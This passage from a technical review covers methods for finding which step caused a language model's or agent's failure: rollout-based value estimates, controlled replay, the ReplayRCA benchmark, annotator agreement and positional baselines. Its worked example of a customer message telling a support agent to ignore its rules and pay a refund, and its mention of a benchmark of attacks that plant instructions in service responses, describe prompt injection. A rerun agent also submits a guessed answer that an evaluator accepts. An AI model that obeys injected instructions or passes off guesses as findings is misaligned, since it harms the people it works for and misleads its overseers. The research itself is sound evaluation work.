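However, the evidence for a general improvement is mixed. Each method had only three training runs, and on some tests the results varied widely between runs. On Olympiad problems, the kind used for training, Qwen2.5-14B scored 25.5% after training with resets and 26.0% with no training.

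The researchers also checked where the second model, OLMo-3-7B, placed its resets on coding problems, using Claude Opus 4.5 as the reference for the first error. About half the resets were at or before that error. The rest were too late, so the model continued from text that already contained a mistake. At least one of four continuations succeeded in 28.7% of cases when the text was clean and 16.3% when it was not, which is the nearly twofold advantage mentioned earlier. Part of this difference may reflect how much of the problem remained, since the clean beginnings were usually shorter.

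### Why influence is not error

A drop in value shows that a step made the right answer less likely, but the step may still be true. Suppose after working out the £12, the model writes "A quarter of £3 is £0.75." This is correct, but it may lead the model to subtract £0.75 from the total, so V could fall before the chain contains any misreading. A reader looking for the first false step should not flag that sentence, but someone trying to improve the model's success rate might want to change it.

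A false step can also have no effect on the outcome, as with the £14 in step 1 or an error in a chain that was already certain to fail. Resampling can miss an error that matters, because a rollout counts as a success whenever its final answer is right, even if its reasoning is unsound.

The value also depends on which model generates the rollouts. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* explicitly writes the estimate as a function of the model that continues the reasoning. A strong model might correct the misread discount every time, so its rollouts would show no drop at step 3. A weak model might fail from a sound prefix because it can't solve the rest of the problem.

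In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) compared rollout labels from four models with the human labels in ProcessBench, and found that some placed the error too early and others too late. The early labels were concentrated on problems that the continuing model seldom solved. With the more capable Qwen model, the late labels were concentrated on problems that the model usually solved, where it could repair the mistake.

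Ding and colleagues partly correct for ability by dividing the value of a prefix by the model's success rate from the question alone and capping the result at 1. For a model that solves the pen problem 70% of the time, a value of 0.70 after step 2 becomes 1, and 0.10 after step 3 becomes 0.14. A weaker model that solves it 20% of the time might have a value of 0.18 after step 2, which becomes 0.90 and no longer suggests an error. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) uses a similar ratio and sets the threshold for a correct step by comparing results with expert labels.

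Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* that a process reward model should judge whether the current step is correct, but labels from rollouts train it to predict whether the attempt will succeed. They trained models on labels from three sources and compared their F1 scores for finding the first error in ProcessBench solutions.

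| Source of the labels | Labelled solutions | School problems (GSM8K) | Olympiad problems (Omni-MATH) | Average of four sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| A judge model | 860,000 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| People | 264,000 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

Rollout labels gave the best result on school problems, where the continuing model rarely fails unless the prefix contains a mistake, and the worst on Olympiad problems, where it often fails even from a sound prefix. The model trained on rollout labels accepted 54% of the sound solutions to the Omni-MATH problems, compared with 86% for the model trained on human labels.

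Zhang and colleagues then kept only the solutions for which the rollouts and the judge model gave the same location for the error. This left about 40% of the data, but a model trained on it did about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels.

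## Replaying a failed run with one step changed

Replay directly tests whether a particular correction would have saved a failed attempt, by having the same agent continue several times from the corrected step. A drop in the success rate shows only that a step mattered, not whether that correction would have worked.

For the pen chain, this means keeping steps 1 and 2, writing that the discount is £3, and letting the model finish. An agent run is harder to restore, because the agent has also changed things outside its own text. If it has already paid a refund, the investigator has to undo the refund before the agent can choose again.

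### Why replay needs a control

Agents sometimes succeed on a second try even without a correction, so an investigator also runs a control by restoring the same state, repeating the agent's original action, and letting the agent continue the same number of times. The difference between the two success rates measures the effect of the correction. If the pen model reaches £11 in four of five continuations from the right discount, but also in three of five from the original £0.75, that is little evidence that the correction helped.

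Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026), in *MASIF*, made this comparison for 50 failed runs in each of seven settings. They used a judge model to find local errors that hadn't decided the outcome on their own, then replayed the runs from those errors with corrections written by Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table gives the share of failed runs that then succeeded.

| Agent system and tasks | Original step repeated | Error corrected |
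|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT, multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 1.0% | 47.2% |
| MathChat, multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 1.0% | 42.0% |
| ChatDev, multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 8.0% | 35.8% |
| MathChat, Olympiad problems | 28.0% | 51.0% |
| MathChat, school problems (GSMPlus) | 42.1% | 49.4% |
| Magentic-One, assistant tasks (GAIA) | 2.7% | 7.6% |
| MrlX, web research | 9.5% | 5.8% |

The corrections clearly helped in the first four settings. In the other three, the 95% interval for the difference includes zero. Looking only at the corrected runs would overstate the benefit on the school problems, where about half the failures recovered with a correction but most of those would have recovered without one.

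Replay can also turn a success into a failure. In the Magentic-One setting, only 36.7% of the runs that originally succeeded did so again when the agents repeated the original step. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) therefore counts rescues and harms separately. The average effect of an intervention is the rescue rate minus the harm rate, so a gain of 20 points could come from 20 rescues and no harms per 100 runs, or from 50 rescues and 30 harms.

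Rerunning the whole task is weaker evidence, because it changes every step at once. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, reran 536 failed web tasks up to three times each, and 6.9% succeeded. One task was to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023. In the rerun, the model still lacked the weather records, but it answered 30% based on general historical patterns, and the evaluator accepted this.

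The replay system SymTrace feeds the agents the recorded model and tool results up to a chosen step, then lets them continue live. Replaying once from a step with suspicious symptoms, with an instruction about those symptoms, repaired 20.15% of the failures. Replaying once from a random step, without that evidence, repaired 3.73%. The experiment doesn't show how much of the advantage came from the choice of step and how much from the instruction.

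### ReplayRCA

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, turned the controlled comparison into a benchmark for models that diagnose failures. A diagnosis consists of a step t and one replacement action a′. Its score, called causal repair, is

ρ(t, a′) = (1/k) Σ Yⱼ(t, a′) − (1/k) Σ Yⱼ(t, aₜ)

where aₜ is the agent's original action and each Y is 1 if a continuation completes the task and 0 if it doesn't. Both actions get k = 5 continuations. If four succeed after the replacement and one after the original action, the score is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, or +60 points.

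The agents work in the simulated back office of an online shop, where they issue refunds, cancel orders, send emails and adjust stock. To restore a state, the benchmark reruns every recorded action and checks that each result matches the record byte for byte. A program compares the shop's final state with the expected one, down to the cent, so the score doesn't depend on a judge model.

The researchers kept only repeatable failures. The agent had to fail at least two of three fresh attempts at the task, and when it repeated its first irreversible action, at most one of five continuations could succeed. This left 62 failures, averaging 66 steps. Thirteen models read each run and were told that it had failed, but not why. They couldn't pass advice to the agent, because the benchmark discards explanations and shortens other text in their replacement actions.

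Grok 4.7 had the highest score, +51.3 points, and Claude Haiku 5.5 had the lowest, +32.3. None of the 78 differences between pairs of models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the scores don't establish a ranking. The effect of reasoning effort varied between models. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored +47.4 at its highest setting, but GPT-6.1 Sol did only slightly better at maximum effort than at medium (+45.2 against +40.6), a difference that could be due to chance. There were five failures that no model repaired.

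To check the control, the researchers also picked steps at random and repeated the agent's own action there. The agents then completed the task 27.7% of the time, but causal repair was −0.6, effectively zero. Without the control, picking a random step and changing nothing would have appeared to repair more than a quarter of the failures. That raw rate is surprisingly high for failures chosen because they recur. One possible reason is that many random steps come before the first irreversible action, so the agent gets to redo more of its work.

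In one run of 44 steps, the agent paid a customer compensation for late deliveries. The only fault the checker found was a missing or incomplete email to the customer. The models proposed these repairs:

| Step | Replacement | Models | Successes after replacement | Successes after original action | Causal repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | Look up one order | 2 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| 34 | Look up a different order | 1 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |
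| 42 | Refund €12.26 instead of €2.66 | 1 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |
| 43 | Send a different email | 7 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| 43 | Send a different email | 2 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +60 |

The €2.66 refund must have been right, since runs that kept it passed the check. The model that chose step 42 replaced this correct payment with a wrong one that the agent couldn't reverse. When the agent repeated the original refund, it then wrote a new email, and three out of five of those runs passed the check.

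Five continuations per action are too few to settle a single case by counting successes alone. If two equally good actions produced three successes between them, all three would come from the same action one time in six. The negative score for step 42 has separate support, because a wrong refund fails the check whatever the agent does next.

A benchmark with labelled steps would have scored the models differently. For the label, Canale and Soulis tried the step that the other models chose most often. GPT-6 Astra matched it in 87% of cases, more than any other model, but ranked eighth for causal repair. Across the 13 models, the rankings by label match and by causal repair had a correlation of only 0.43. Noise accounts for some of the mismatch, because even the repair rankings from two random halves of the failures had an average correlation of just 0.47. The most popular step still had a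 higher average repair than other steps, at +48.1 compared with +30.5.

Diagnosing a finished run may also be a different skill from stopping a mistake as it happens. In a second test, a supervising model was shown each irreversible action before the agent took it, and could replace one action per run. The supervisor wasn't told whether the run would fail, and the researchers mixed in 25 successful runs to measure false alarms. GPT-6.1 Sol scored +45.2 as a diagnoser but +30.6 as a supervisor on the same 62 failures. The other three models that took both tests showed no clear difference.

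GPT-6.1 Sol often intervened early. On failing runs, 81% of its interventions made the agent read something, such as a document or an order, compared with 41% to 48% for the other supervisors. After reading it, the agent could still make the same mistake later.

### Using replay to find the step

ReplayRCA scores diagnoses that a model has already made, while *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses replay to find the responsible step. The software can force a particular action, change what a tool returned, edit the earlier messages or switch to another model. Its basic test is to let the agent choose again at each step and see how the outcomes change.

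Suppose a customer's message tells a support agent to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to pay, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. If the agent decides against paying in 40% of fresh attempts, restarting the run at the lookup prevents 40% of the bad refunds. The lookup was harmless, and restarting there helps only because the agent then repeats the decision. Restarting at the decision also prevents 40%, but restarting after it prevents almost none.

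Shah therefore selects the latest step at which choosing again has an effect whose confidence interval excludes zero, and calls it the point of commitment. In this example, it is the decision to pay. When the chance of a different outcome falls gradually, the step selected by this rule depends on the sample size. If the agent backs out of 2% of refunds after deciding to pay, a small sample will miss this, but a large enough one will detect it and move the point of commitment a step later.

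No single step is fully responsible when a run fails only because two steps both go wrong. In one of Shah's synthetic tests, the analytic result implies that each step goes wrong 30% of the time when the agent chooses again. Keeping both mistakes makes failure certain, and choosing again at both steps lowers the chance of failure to 0.3², or 9%. The total effect is the difference, 0.91.

Measuring each step separately gives the wrong total. Choosing again at both steps reduces failure from 100% to 9%, an effect of 0.91. Choosing again at only one step reduces failure to 30%, an effect of 0.70 for each step, or 1.40 together. If the agent is already choosing again at the other step, each effect is only 0.30 − 0.09 = 0.21. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing credit, averages the two cases and gives each step 0.455, which adds up to the correct total of 0.91. The software's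 estimates were 0.44 and 0.45. Shah tested the method only on synthetic models with known causes, and it doesn't cover tools with real side effects.

In *CausalFlow*, Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) have a model write three corrections for each step of a failed run. They count the step as responsible for the failure if any of the three leads to success, and keep the smallest edit that works. The method repaired 555 of 1,299 failures, or 42.7%.

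One success in three attempts is a weak test without a control. If an agent would succeed 20% of the time anyway, at least one of three runs with useless corrections would succeed 49% of the time. On two sets of web tasks, a model predicted whether the corrected run would succeed, and the agent didn't run it. The researchers checked 30 repairs from each set by hand and found that about 91% and 86% of the accepted ones were valid.

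The model that wrote the corrections could also see the reference answer, although it was instructed not to use the answer directly. Withholding the answer lowered the repair rate by 21 percentage points on SealQA Hard, where the reported rate was only 21.9%. Withholding it slightly improved the rate on the programming problems, where tests could check the result. So for some web tasks, successful repairs may depend more on access to the answer than on which step was corrected.

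*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats each diagnosis as a hypothesis. A long run often contains several attempts at the task, each with a new plan, so a model looks for one mistake in each attempt. It then edits the plan or an instruction to another agent, and the agents continue the run from there three times. The diagnosis counts as validated if at least two continuations succeed, and as refuted if the agents carry out the edit in at least two but get little further.

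In one refuted case, a model attributed the failure to a web-browsing agent not finding a file, but the agent had already opened it. Telling the agent to open the file changed nothing. In another case, the new instruction told the agent to jump to the bottom of a page, but it had no tool for that and scrolled down only one screen. That result was inconclusive, as were 58% and 67% of the results on the two harder sets of tasks. After the researchers added a scrolling tool and improved the handling of PDF files, edits of this kind solved three previously inconclusive cases.

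DoVer's interventions succeeded in 17.6% of continuations on those harder sets, 27.5% on an easier one and 49.0% on school mathematics problems. Ma and colleagues didn't repeat the original action as a control. The mathematics result came from MathChat on GSMPlus, where Huang and colleagues later rescued 42.1% of failed runs by replaying them unchanged. The models and runs differed, so the gap between the two figures doesn't measure the interventions' effect, but second tries could explain much of the 49.0%. They are less likely to explain the successes on the GAIA tasks, where replay alone rescued only 2.7% of failures.

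### Checking that the replay matches the original

A control compares two continuations from the same restored state, but that state may differ from the original run's. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, November 2026) proposed a standard for claims that an agent failed because of something in its history. The same agent should continue from the same restored state with only that part of the history changed. A judge that reads a finished log can't distinguish a cause from something that merely accompanied the failure.

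They also want researchers to measure how closely a restored state behaves like the original before interpreting any results. They acknowledge that several earlier methods, including DoVer and Causal Agent Replay, run real interventions, but they found no report of this measurement for any of them.

Their own experiment shows that a saved state can look correct and still be wrong. They saved 24 states from a simulated environment in which tools fail at random, using a fixed program in place of an agent. Five copies of each state always behaved identically, but they diverged from the original run for 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and for 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

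The saved states left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers. Every copy therefore started from the same wrong position and had the same wrong tool failures, so comparing the copies with each other could never have revealed the problem. Saving the position removed all the divergences, none of which had affected the final result, because the program retried each tool until it worked. It is unknown how often such a fault would mislead a real diagnosis.

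Comparing success rates doesn't require exact replay, as long as the restored and original states lead to the same distribution of outcomes. Exact replay may be impossible with commercial models. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same random seed to a model hosted by another company, none of the four comparable responses matched. On a server they controlled, all 34 matched.

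*Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (Liu and Lu, 2026) shows that whether a replay matches the original run depends on what is compared. Liu and Lu replayed the recorded code from 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated collection of everyday apps. With the declared settings, 42 replays matched the record in their printed output, database changes and test results. Resetting the random numbers before every interaction raised this to 68. Most of the additional matches had previously differed only in text about when a login expired, and only four had differed in database contents.

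Two reconstructions of the same run can pass all three checks and still differ. In one such case, one reconstruction had used 20 different login tokens and the other had used the same token throughout. Liu and Lu added a short program that logged out with the current token and then tried the first one. The first token still worked in one reconstruction, allowing the program to add a playlist, but failed in the other. A correction that relied on that login could therefore succeed or fail because of a difference that none of the checks covered.

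### Limits of replay

Many environments can't be restored. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) lists irreversible actions, dependence on outside services and the cost of running the agent again as obstacles. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) adds state that the text of a run doesn't record. Websites also change between runs. In one replay by Luan and colleagues, Wikipedia refused a request because of too much traffic, although it had answered the same request in the original run.

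Excluding runs that fail to replay can bias the results. *Lost in Recovery* (2026), which studies agents that operate a computer through its screen, repeats the recorded clicks to rebuild an earlier state. Small differences in timing can put the replay out of step with the recording. The researchers retried failed replays up to three times and excluded cases that still failed, so their results may not apply to tasks where timing matters most.

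A run can fail because the software that passes the agent's commands to the computer alters a correct command. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* that, in real sessions, Claude Code's command-line tool altered 12.0% of the commands that contained code, special characters or long text. Judgements based on the logs blamed the model for 95.1% of the failures, although this software had caused more than half of them. If a replay substitutes a command that the software leaves intact, the run may succeed, and the agent's correct original command will look like the mistake.

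The outcome also depends on the replacement. In the refund example, three models chose step 34 and replaced it with an order lookup, but looking up one order gave +60 points and looking up the other gave +20. A low score can therefore mean that the step was right but the correction was wrong. ReplayRCA allows only one action and almost no text in a correction, because a correction that completes much of the agent's task can also raise the score.

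A successful repair also doesn't show that the diagnosing model understood the whole task. In 17 failures from the benchmark's hardest level, the agent never opened an image the task relied on. A model that can't read images could still repair such a run by making the agent open the image, and the two text-only models did about as well as the others at that level.

The step that is easiest to repair may not be the earliest cause of the failure. Suppose an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40. Making it read the policy may save the run, but so may correcting the payment. Late corrections can succeed more often because the agent has fewer steps left to get wrong. When models chose to replace the final step, 90% of continuations succeeded, but in most of these cases the original run was missing a single action at the end.

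Other failures have no single repair. The 13 runs in ReplayRCA with three or more kinds of fault had an average causal repair of only +13.4 points. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) could confirm a decisive step by replay in just 66 of 596 failures from a separate collection of customer-service runs. Canale and Soulis accept any step from which one correction works, because an operator mainly needs the repair. They say researchers studying why agents fail also need labels for the original cause.

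## Whether step labels and scores can be trusted

ReplayRCA scores a repair by whether it works, but most measures of localisation compare a method's choice with a step that people marked. A method can therefore lose points for a reasonable choice if careful annotators often mark different steps in the same chain. If the marked steps tend to fall in the same place, it can also gain points by choosing steps there without using the chain's content.

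### How far annotators agree

Yeadon and colleagues piloted their labelling scheme before their main study. Six annotators, guided by a training video and worked examples, independently labelled 18 solutions to hard physics questions.

| What two annotators had to agree on | Share of pairs that agreed |
|---|---|
| Whether the final answer is right | 93.0% |
| Whether the solution contains an error | 85.9% |
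| The first false step, to within one step | 64.3% |
| The first false step, exactly | 43.4% |

People evidently find it much easier to see that something is wrong than to say where the error began. High agreement can also mean very little. The annotators rated each solution's coherence too, but the researchers dropped that question because 92.2% of the ratings were the same.

In the main study, physicists labelled 174 of the 237 solutions, and two language models debated the labels for all 237. Where both sides named a step, they chose the same one 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% for random choices. The lead author settled 42 of the final labels. For the other 63 solutions, the only independent labels came from models.

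Figures for agent runs look better at first sight. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, present TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failed runs, and report agreement as Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Here Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.72 for the responsible agent and 0.64 for the decisive step. An alpha of 0.64 means that the observed disagreement was 36% of the level expected by chance, not that the annotators agreed on 64% of the runs. Chen and colleagues also say they divided the runs among three annotators, so it is unclear how many runs more than one person labelled before the group discussed them.

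The three annotators of Who&When were unsure of 15% to 30% of their own labels. They discussed the uncertain ones until everyone agreed, so the published benchmark gives one label per run and doesn't show which labels were in doubt. Even though the three agreed after discussion, a fourth annotator might have chosen a different step.

### Why annotators choose different steps

Annotators disagree partly because a false start can look like an error, as in the physics annotators' disputes over exploration. Two neighbouring steps can also both be defensible choices. Suppose a model writes "A quarter of £3 is £0.75" and then "Taking that off £12 leaves £11.25". One annotator might mark the first step, because the misreading of the discount begins to show there, while another marks the second, because the first is true. This may be why agreement in the pilot rose by 21 points when labels one step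 apart counted as agreement.

Agent runs add further complications. Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 of the Who&When runs and considered the label doubtful in 14. Nine of these contained several separate attempts at the task, and in five the agents had failed to coordinate. In seven, the reviewers found no clear error at the labelled step. (Some runs had more than one of these problems.)

The first two occur together in one run. The agents made four attempts to find a web page, each with a new plan and its own mistakes. They scrolled through the site in the first attempt and used its calendar in the second. During the second, the coordinating agent told the browsing agent to click a control that didn't exist, and the browsing agent clicked an unrelated one without reporting the problem. An annotator who has to name one step must choose among the attempts, and then between two agents that were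 both at fault.

Who&When records what each agent wrote but not everything it received, so a reader may be unable to tell whether an agent ignored a fact or never saw it. Chen and colleagues estimate that these missing inputs prevent a reliable diagnosis in at least 21% of the runs. On their own benchmark, a GPT-4o judge that could look up individual steps found the right one in 30% of runs when given full records, but in 17% when given only the agents' outputs.

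Benchmarks also define responsibility differently. Suppose one agent invents a fact and, two steps later, a fact-checking agent fails to catch it. TraceElephant assigns responsibility to the fact-checking agent, because the run was recoverable until then. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the invented fact is the decisive step if correcting it would have saved the run. The same answer may therefore be marked correct on one benchmark and wrong on the other.

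### The dispute over single labels

Ma and colleagues conclude that asking for a single step is often ill-posed, because several different changes can each repair the same run. They found that GPT-4o matched the label in 44% of the runs they considered clear and 24% of the doubtful ones, while GPT-5 matched it in 53% and 7%. The gap is larger for GPT-5, but its 7% is one run out of 14. The reviewers had also compared models' answers with the labels, which may have influenced which labels they doubted.

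Kim and colleagues (2026) go further in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* and drop the single label. They hired three experts to mark every step that contributed to the failure in each of 289 failed runs, and to give a reason and a better action for each step. The experts disagreed in up to about 60% of cases. In one example, an analyst who expects the agents to start with a web search blames a different step from one who would also accept starting with code. Each step gets a consensus rate, which is the share of experts who marked it. A developer can begin with the steps that all three marked.

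On this benchmark, models that gave several answers matched the experts' views well, which led In and colleagues to blame the poor results on Who&When mainly on its single labels. That conclusion is too strong, because any model will match more often, whatever its ability, if it can give several answers and each can match any of several labels.

A single label is practical because it gives different methods the same target. Zhang and colleagues label the earliest decisive error, and Yeadon and colleagues label the first false step. Both rules allow a failure to have more than one cause. But in the pilot, people chose different steps more often than not, even though the rule required no causal judgement.

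Single labels seem more useful for averages than for individual runs. For the hand-built team in Who&When, all three original reading methods correctly identified the agent most often at fault, but they usually got the step wrong. A developer could use that result to decide which agent to improve, but could not rely on the predicted step when debugging a particular run.

Researchers can also locate the faulty step without annotators by causing the failure themselves. *ReCast* (2026) describes a benchmark, Who&When Pro, built by injecting an error at one step of a successful run and keeping the run only if it then fails. This produced 12,326 failures with a known faulty step, though some might have failed from that point by chance even without the injected error. The injection can also leave marks that real errors lack.

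### Scoring well by position alone

In October 2026, Naagarajan and Streif tested how well rules could do without reading a run, using failures from τ-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop. The simplest rule always names the last step.

| Agent and tasks | Failed runs | Always naming the last step | Naming a step at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, shop | 110 | 96% | 31% |
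| Llama 3.1 8B, airline | 34 | 88% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, airline | 39 | 67% | 14% |
| Gemma 2 27B, airline | 27 | 41% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, airline | 47 | 15% | 11% |

Random choice does so well in the second row because 14 of the 34 runs have only one step. The last-step rule does well in the first three rows because of how the researchers made the labels. A program looked for the earliest change to the database after which the correct actions could no longer produce the required result. If there was none, the program labeled the point where the agent gave up, which is nearly always at the end. The Qwen agent more often made such a change partway through, so the last-step rule fails on its runs.

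In the larger set, replay confirmed a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures, including 36.4% of the airline failures and 2.3% of the shop failures. In most of the others, the agent had stopped too early, when the right actions could still have completed the task. Replay counted a step as decisive only if the task could no longer succeed after it, which is stricter than the usual definition. Under the usual definition, replacing "I'll transfer you to a colleague" with the refund the customer wanted may well count as a correction that saves the run. The last step can therefore be a sensible label for an agent that gives up, but a method shouldn't get credit for finding it if a rule that never reads the run finds it too.

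When Naagarajan and Streif kept only failures with a verified step, just 38 runs were left, many of them evidently short. On these runs, the best positional rule was right 44.2% of the time and random choice 42.5%.

The convention also makes judge models look worse than they are. On airline runs of at least six steps, GPT-4o chose one of the first two steps in 18 of 32 cases, apparently because it was looking for an early cause. A second judge, Mistral Small, matched the label on 41% of the Llama 8B airline runs. It matched on 85% when its prompt explained that the label for an abandoned task marks the point of giving up. Always naming the last step does slightly better, at 88%.

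### Positional lift

Naagarajan and Streif propose that researchers report a method's gain over the best positional baseline. The positional lift of a method f is

L = Acc(f) − A_pos

where Acc(f) is the method's accuracy and A_pos is the accuracy of the best of three rules: always the first step, always the middle one, or always the last. To avoid choosing the rule on the same runs that test it, they pick the best rule on a random half of the runs, score it on the other half, and average over many such splits.

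Suppose a benchmark has 200 failed runs. Always naming the first step is correct in 30 runs, always naming the middle step in 24, and always naming the last step in 90, so A_pos is about 45%. A method that is correct in 100 runs has an accuracy of 50% but a lift of only 5 points. On a second benchmark, the best of these rules is correct in 16% of runs and another method in 40%. That method's lift is 24 points, which is stronger evidence that it can find the decisive step, even though its accuracy is lower.

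The 5 points might also be luck. Say the method alone is right in 35 runs, the rule alone in 25, and both in 65. The standard error of the lift is then

√(35 + 25 − (35 − 25)² / 200) / 200

or about 3.9 points, so a 95% interval runs from roughly −2.5 to 12.5.

Guessing from a step's position helps much less on mathematics benchmarks than on agent benchmarks. On the four parts of ProcessBench, the best of the three positional rules was right 16% to 23% of the time, about 1.1 times as often as a random choice. On the agent benchmarks, that ratio averaged between 1.9 and 3.3. Naagarajan and Streif tested 30 combinations of method and benchmark. Six clearly beat the positional rule, and all six used judge models on ProcessBench.

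The correction depends on which rules are allowed. In the automatically built teams of Who&When, the best of the three original rules scores 14%, but always naming the second step scores 26%. That is about the same as the 25.5% GPT-4o reached in 2025 when it was given the correct answer and read one step at a time. The later methods in the comparison above reached 38% to 50% on the same teams, so this rule can't explain their results.

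Even the random baseline is uncertain. In a run of n steps, a randomly chosen step is right with probability 1/n. For the automatically built teams, Naagarajan and Streif get an average of 12.0%, whereas Zhang and colleagues had reported 19.1%. When GPT-4o read the whole log at once, it did worse than chance if the baseline is 19.1%, but very slightly better if it is 12.0%.

### Clues left in the benchmarks

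A rule can also score well by exploiting clues in the text. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) examined three benchmarks. For each, they found a simple predictor that matched or beat GPT-4.1 without comparing steps with one another, which a real diagnosis usually requires.

Who&When Pro trained a classifier that scores each step by the words in its reasoning and picks the step with the highest score. It found the injected error in all 311 runs of ALFAgent, a system that plays text-based household games, while GPT-4.1 found it in 58.8% of them. On a second system, the classifier found the error in 95.2% of runs. It gave high weights to common words such as "already", "so" and "now". Its success may mean that the injection process left a recognisable style, or that the faulty steps state their mistakes plainly enough for a careful reader to spot them without seeing the other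 steps. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

ALFAgent runs contain an even simpler clue. After the injected error, the agent continues without writing any reasoning, so the last step with reasoning is the one with the error in 310 of the 311 runs. To test whether judges use this clue, Xu and Gao left the error in place and filled the later steps with reasoning about the task.

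| Judge | Before | Change after reasoning was added |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8% | −4.2 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.2% | −9.0 points |
| Small models trained on the benchmark's labels | 99.7–100% | −31 to −99 points |

The trained models had apparently learned to detect where the reasoning stops. They would have beaten GPT-4.1 by 41 points on a leaderboard, but would be of little use on a run in which the agent keeps explaining itself after its mistake.

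AFTraj, the second benchmark, mixes 108 injected errors with 55 natural ones. A classifier that reads only the words of the current turn tied with GPT-4.1 at 82 correct out of 163 runs, but both were right on only 36 of the same runs. The classifier found 65.7% of the injected errors and 20.0% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% and 54.5%. If the benchmark had equal numbers of injected and natural errors, GPT-4.1 would lead by 51% to 43%. The coding failures were all injected and most of the failures in general agent tasks were natural, so the type of task may explain part of the difference.

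Pakhomov and Nijkamp found a similar problem in a collection of attacks on agents. The benchmark's designers had put the malicious instructions in responses from online services in 84.6% of the tasks that could be classified. Such responses delivered the instructions in 84.9% of the successful attacks, so that figure may reflect the benchmark's design rather than a weakness of the agents.

In the third benchmark, Aegis, the task is to identify the set of agents at fault. Xu and Gao found that blaming every agent scores 49.2% on the benchmark's main measure, an F1 that gives partial credit, against 50.0% for GPT-4.1. But blaming every agent identifies exactly the right set in 1.5% of conversations, while GPT-4.1 does so in 20.7%. That difference would matter to someone repairing the system, who would waste time on each wrongly blamed agent.

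### Near misses and chance

Many evaluators also count an answer as right if it falls within a few steps of the label. This makes sense when a person will read the surrounding steps anyway, and it allows for labels that could reasonably have been one step earlier or later. Zhang and colleagues scored GPT-4o this way on the hand-built team's runs, which average about 50 steps.

| Reading method | Exact step | Within 1 | Within 3 | Within 5 |
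|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole run | 4.4% | 12.1% | 30.2% | 43.1% |
| One step at a time | 7.9% | 14.7% | 18.1% | 33.6% |
| Repeated halving | 6.9% | 13.8% | 22.4% | 36.2% |

The ranking of methods reverses as the window of steps counted as correct widens. Reading the whole run seldom finds the exact step but more often finds the right area. The choice of window can therefore determine which method looks best, so researchers should set it before they see the results.

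A window of d steps on either side covers up to 2d + 1 steps. A window of five covers at most 22% of a 50-step run, but in a ten-step run it makes a guess of step 5 always right. Zhang and colleagues left out the automatically built teams for this reason.

To compare chains of different lengths, evaluators can correct for chance:

corrected score = (A − C) / (1 − C)

where A is the accuracy and C is the accuracy of random choice. An accuracy of 50% becomes 33% for chains of four steps (C = 25%) and 47% for chains of 20 steps (C = 5%). The same formula turns the 51.4% agreement between physicists and models into 43%. If the evaluator counts near misses as correct, C has to count them too.

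This correction assumes that every step is equally likely to carry the label. Where labels cluster, A_pos is a better choice for C, but the corrected score becomes unstable when the positional rule is nearly perfect. On the shop runs, always naming the last step was right 96% of the time, so a method with 12% accuracy got a corrected score of about −23, where 1 is perfect.

### What to report with an accuracy figure

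A localisation method's accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing about the labels, the baselines and the kinds of mistake the method makes. The table shows what a sound report could contain, using invented results for a method tested on 200 failed runs and 100 successful ones.

| Item | Invented example |
|---|---|
| What the label means | The earliest step whose correction would have saved the run; if the agent gave up, the step where it stopped |
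| Agreement before discussion | Two people labelled every run and chose the same step in 55%; a third settled the rest |
| What the method could see | All inputs and outputs, but not the reference answer |
| Exact accuracy | 41% |
| Best rule that ignores the text | 22%, by always naming the second step |
| Lift, with a 95% interval | 19 points (10 to 28) |
| Within two steps | 58%, against 39% for the best such rule |
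| Other outcomes on failed runs | Too early 12%, too late 32%, no error reported 15% |
| False alarms on successful runs | 9% |
| Natural and injected errors | 35% of 120 and 50% of 80 |

A confidence interval has to account for runs that resemble each other. Yeadon and colleagues had three solutions to each physics question, and a hard question can mislead a judge on all three. So they randomly resampled whole questions, keeping each question's solutions together, and recalculated the results 2,000 times. Treating the 237 solutions as independent would have made the intervals too narrow.

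Agreement with annotators is not enough to support a report on why runs failed. Under the standard that Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose, researchers can either replay every run or use a diagnostic method that has proved accurate on a representative set of failures whose causes replay has confirmed. The second option would make large-scale diagnosis feasible, but the set needs to include failures that are hard to settle by replay, such as those with several causes.

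## Whether the written steps show where the decision was made

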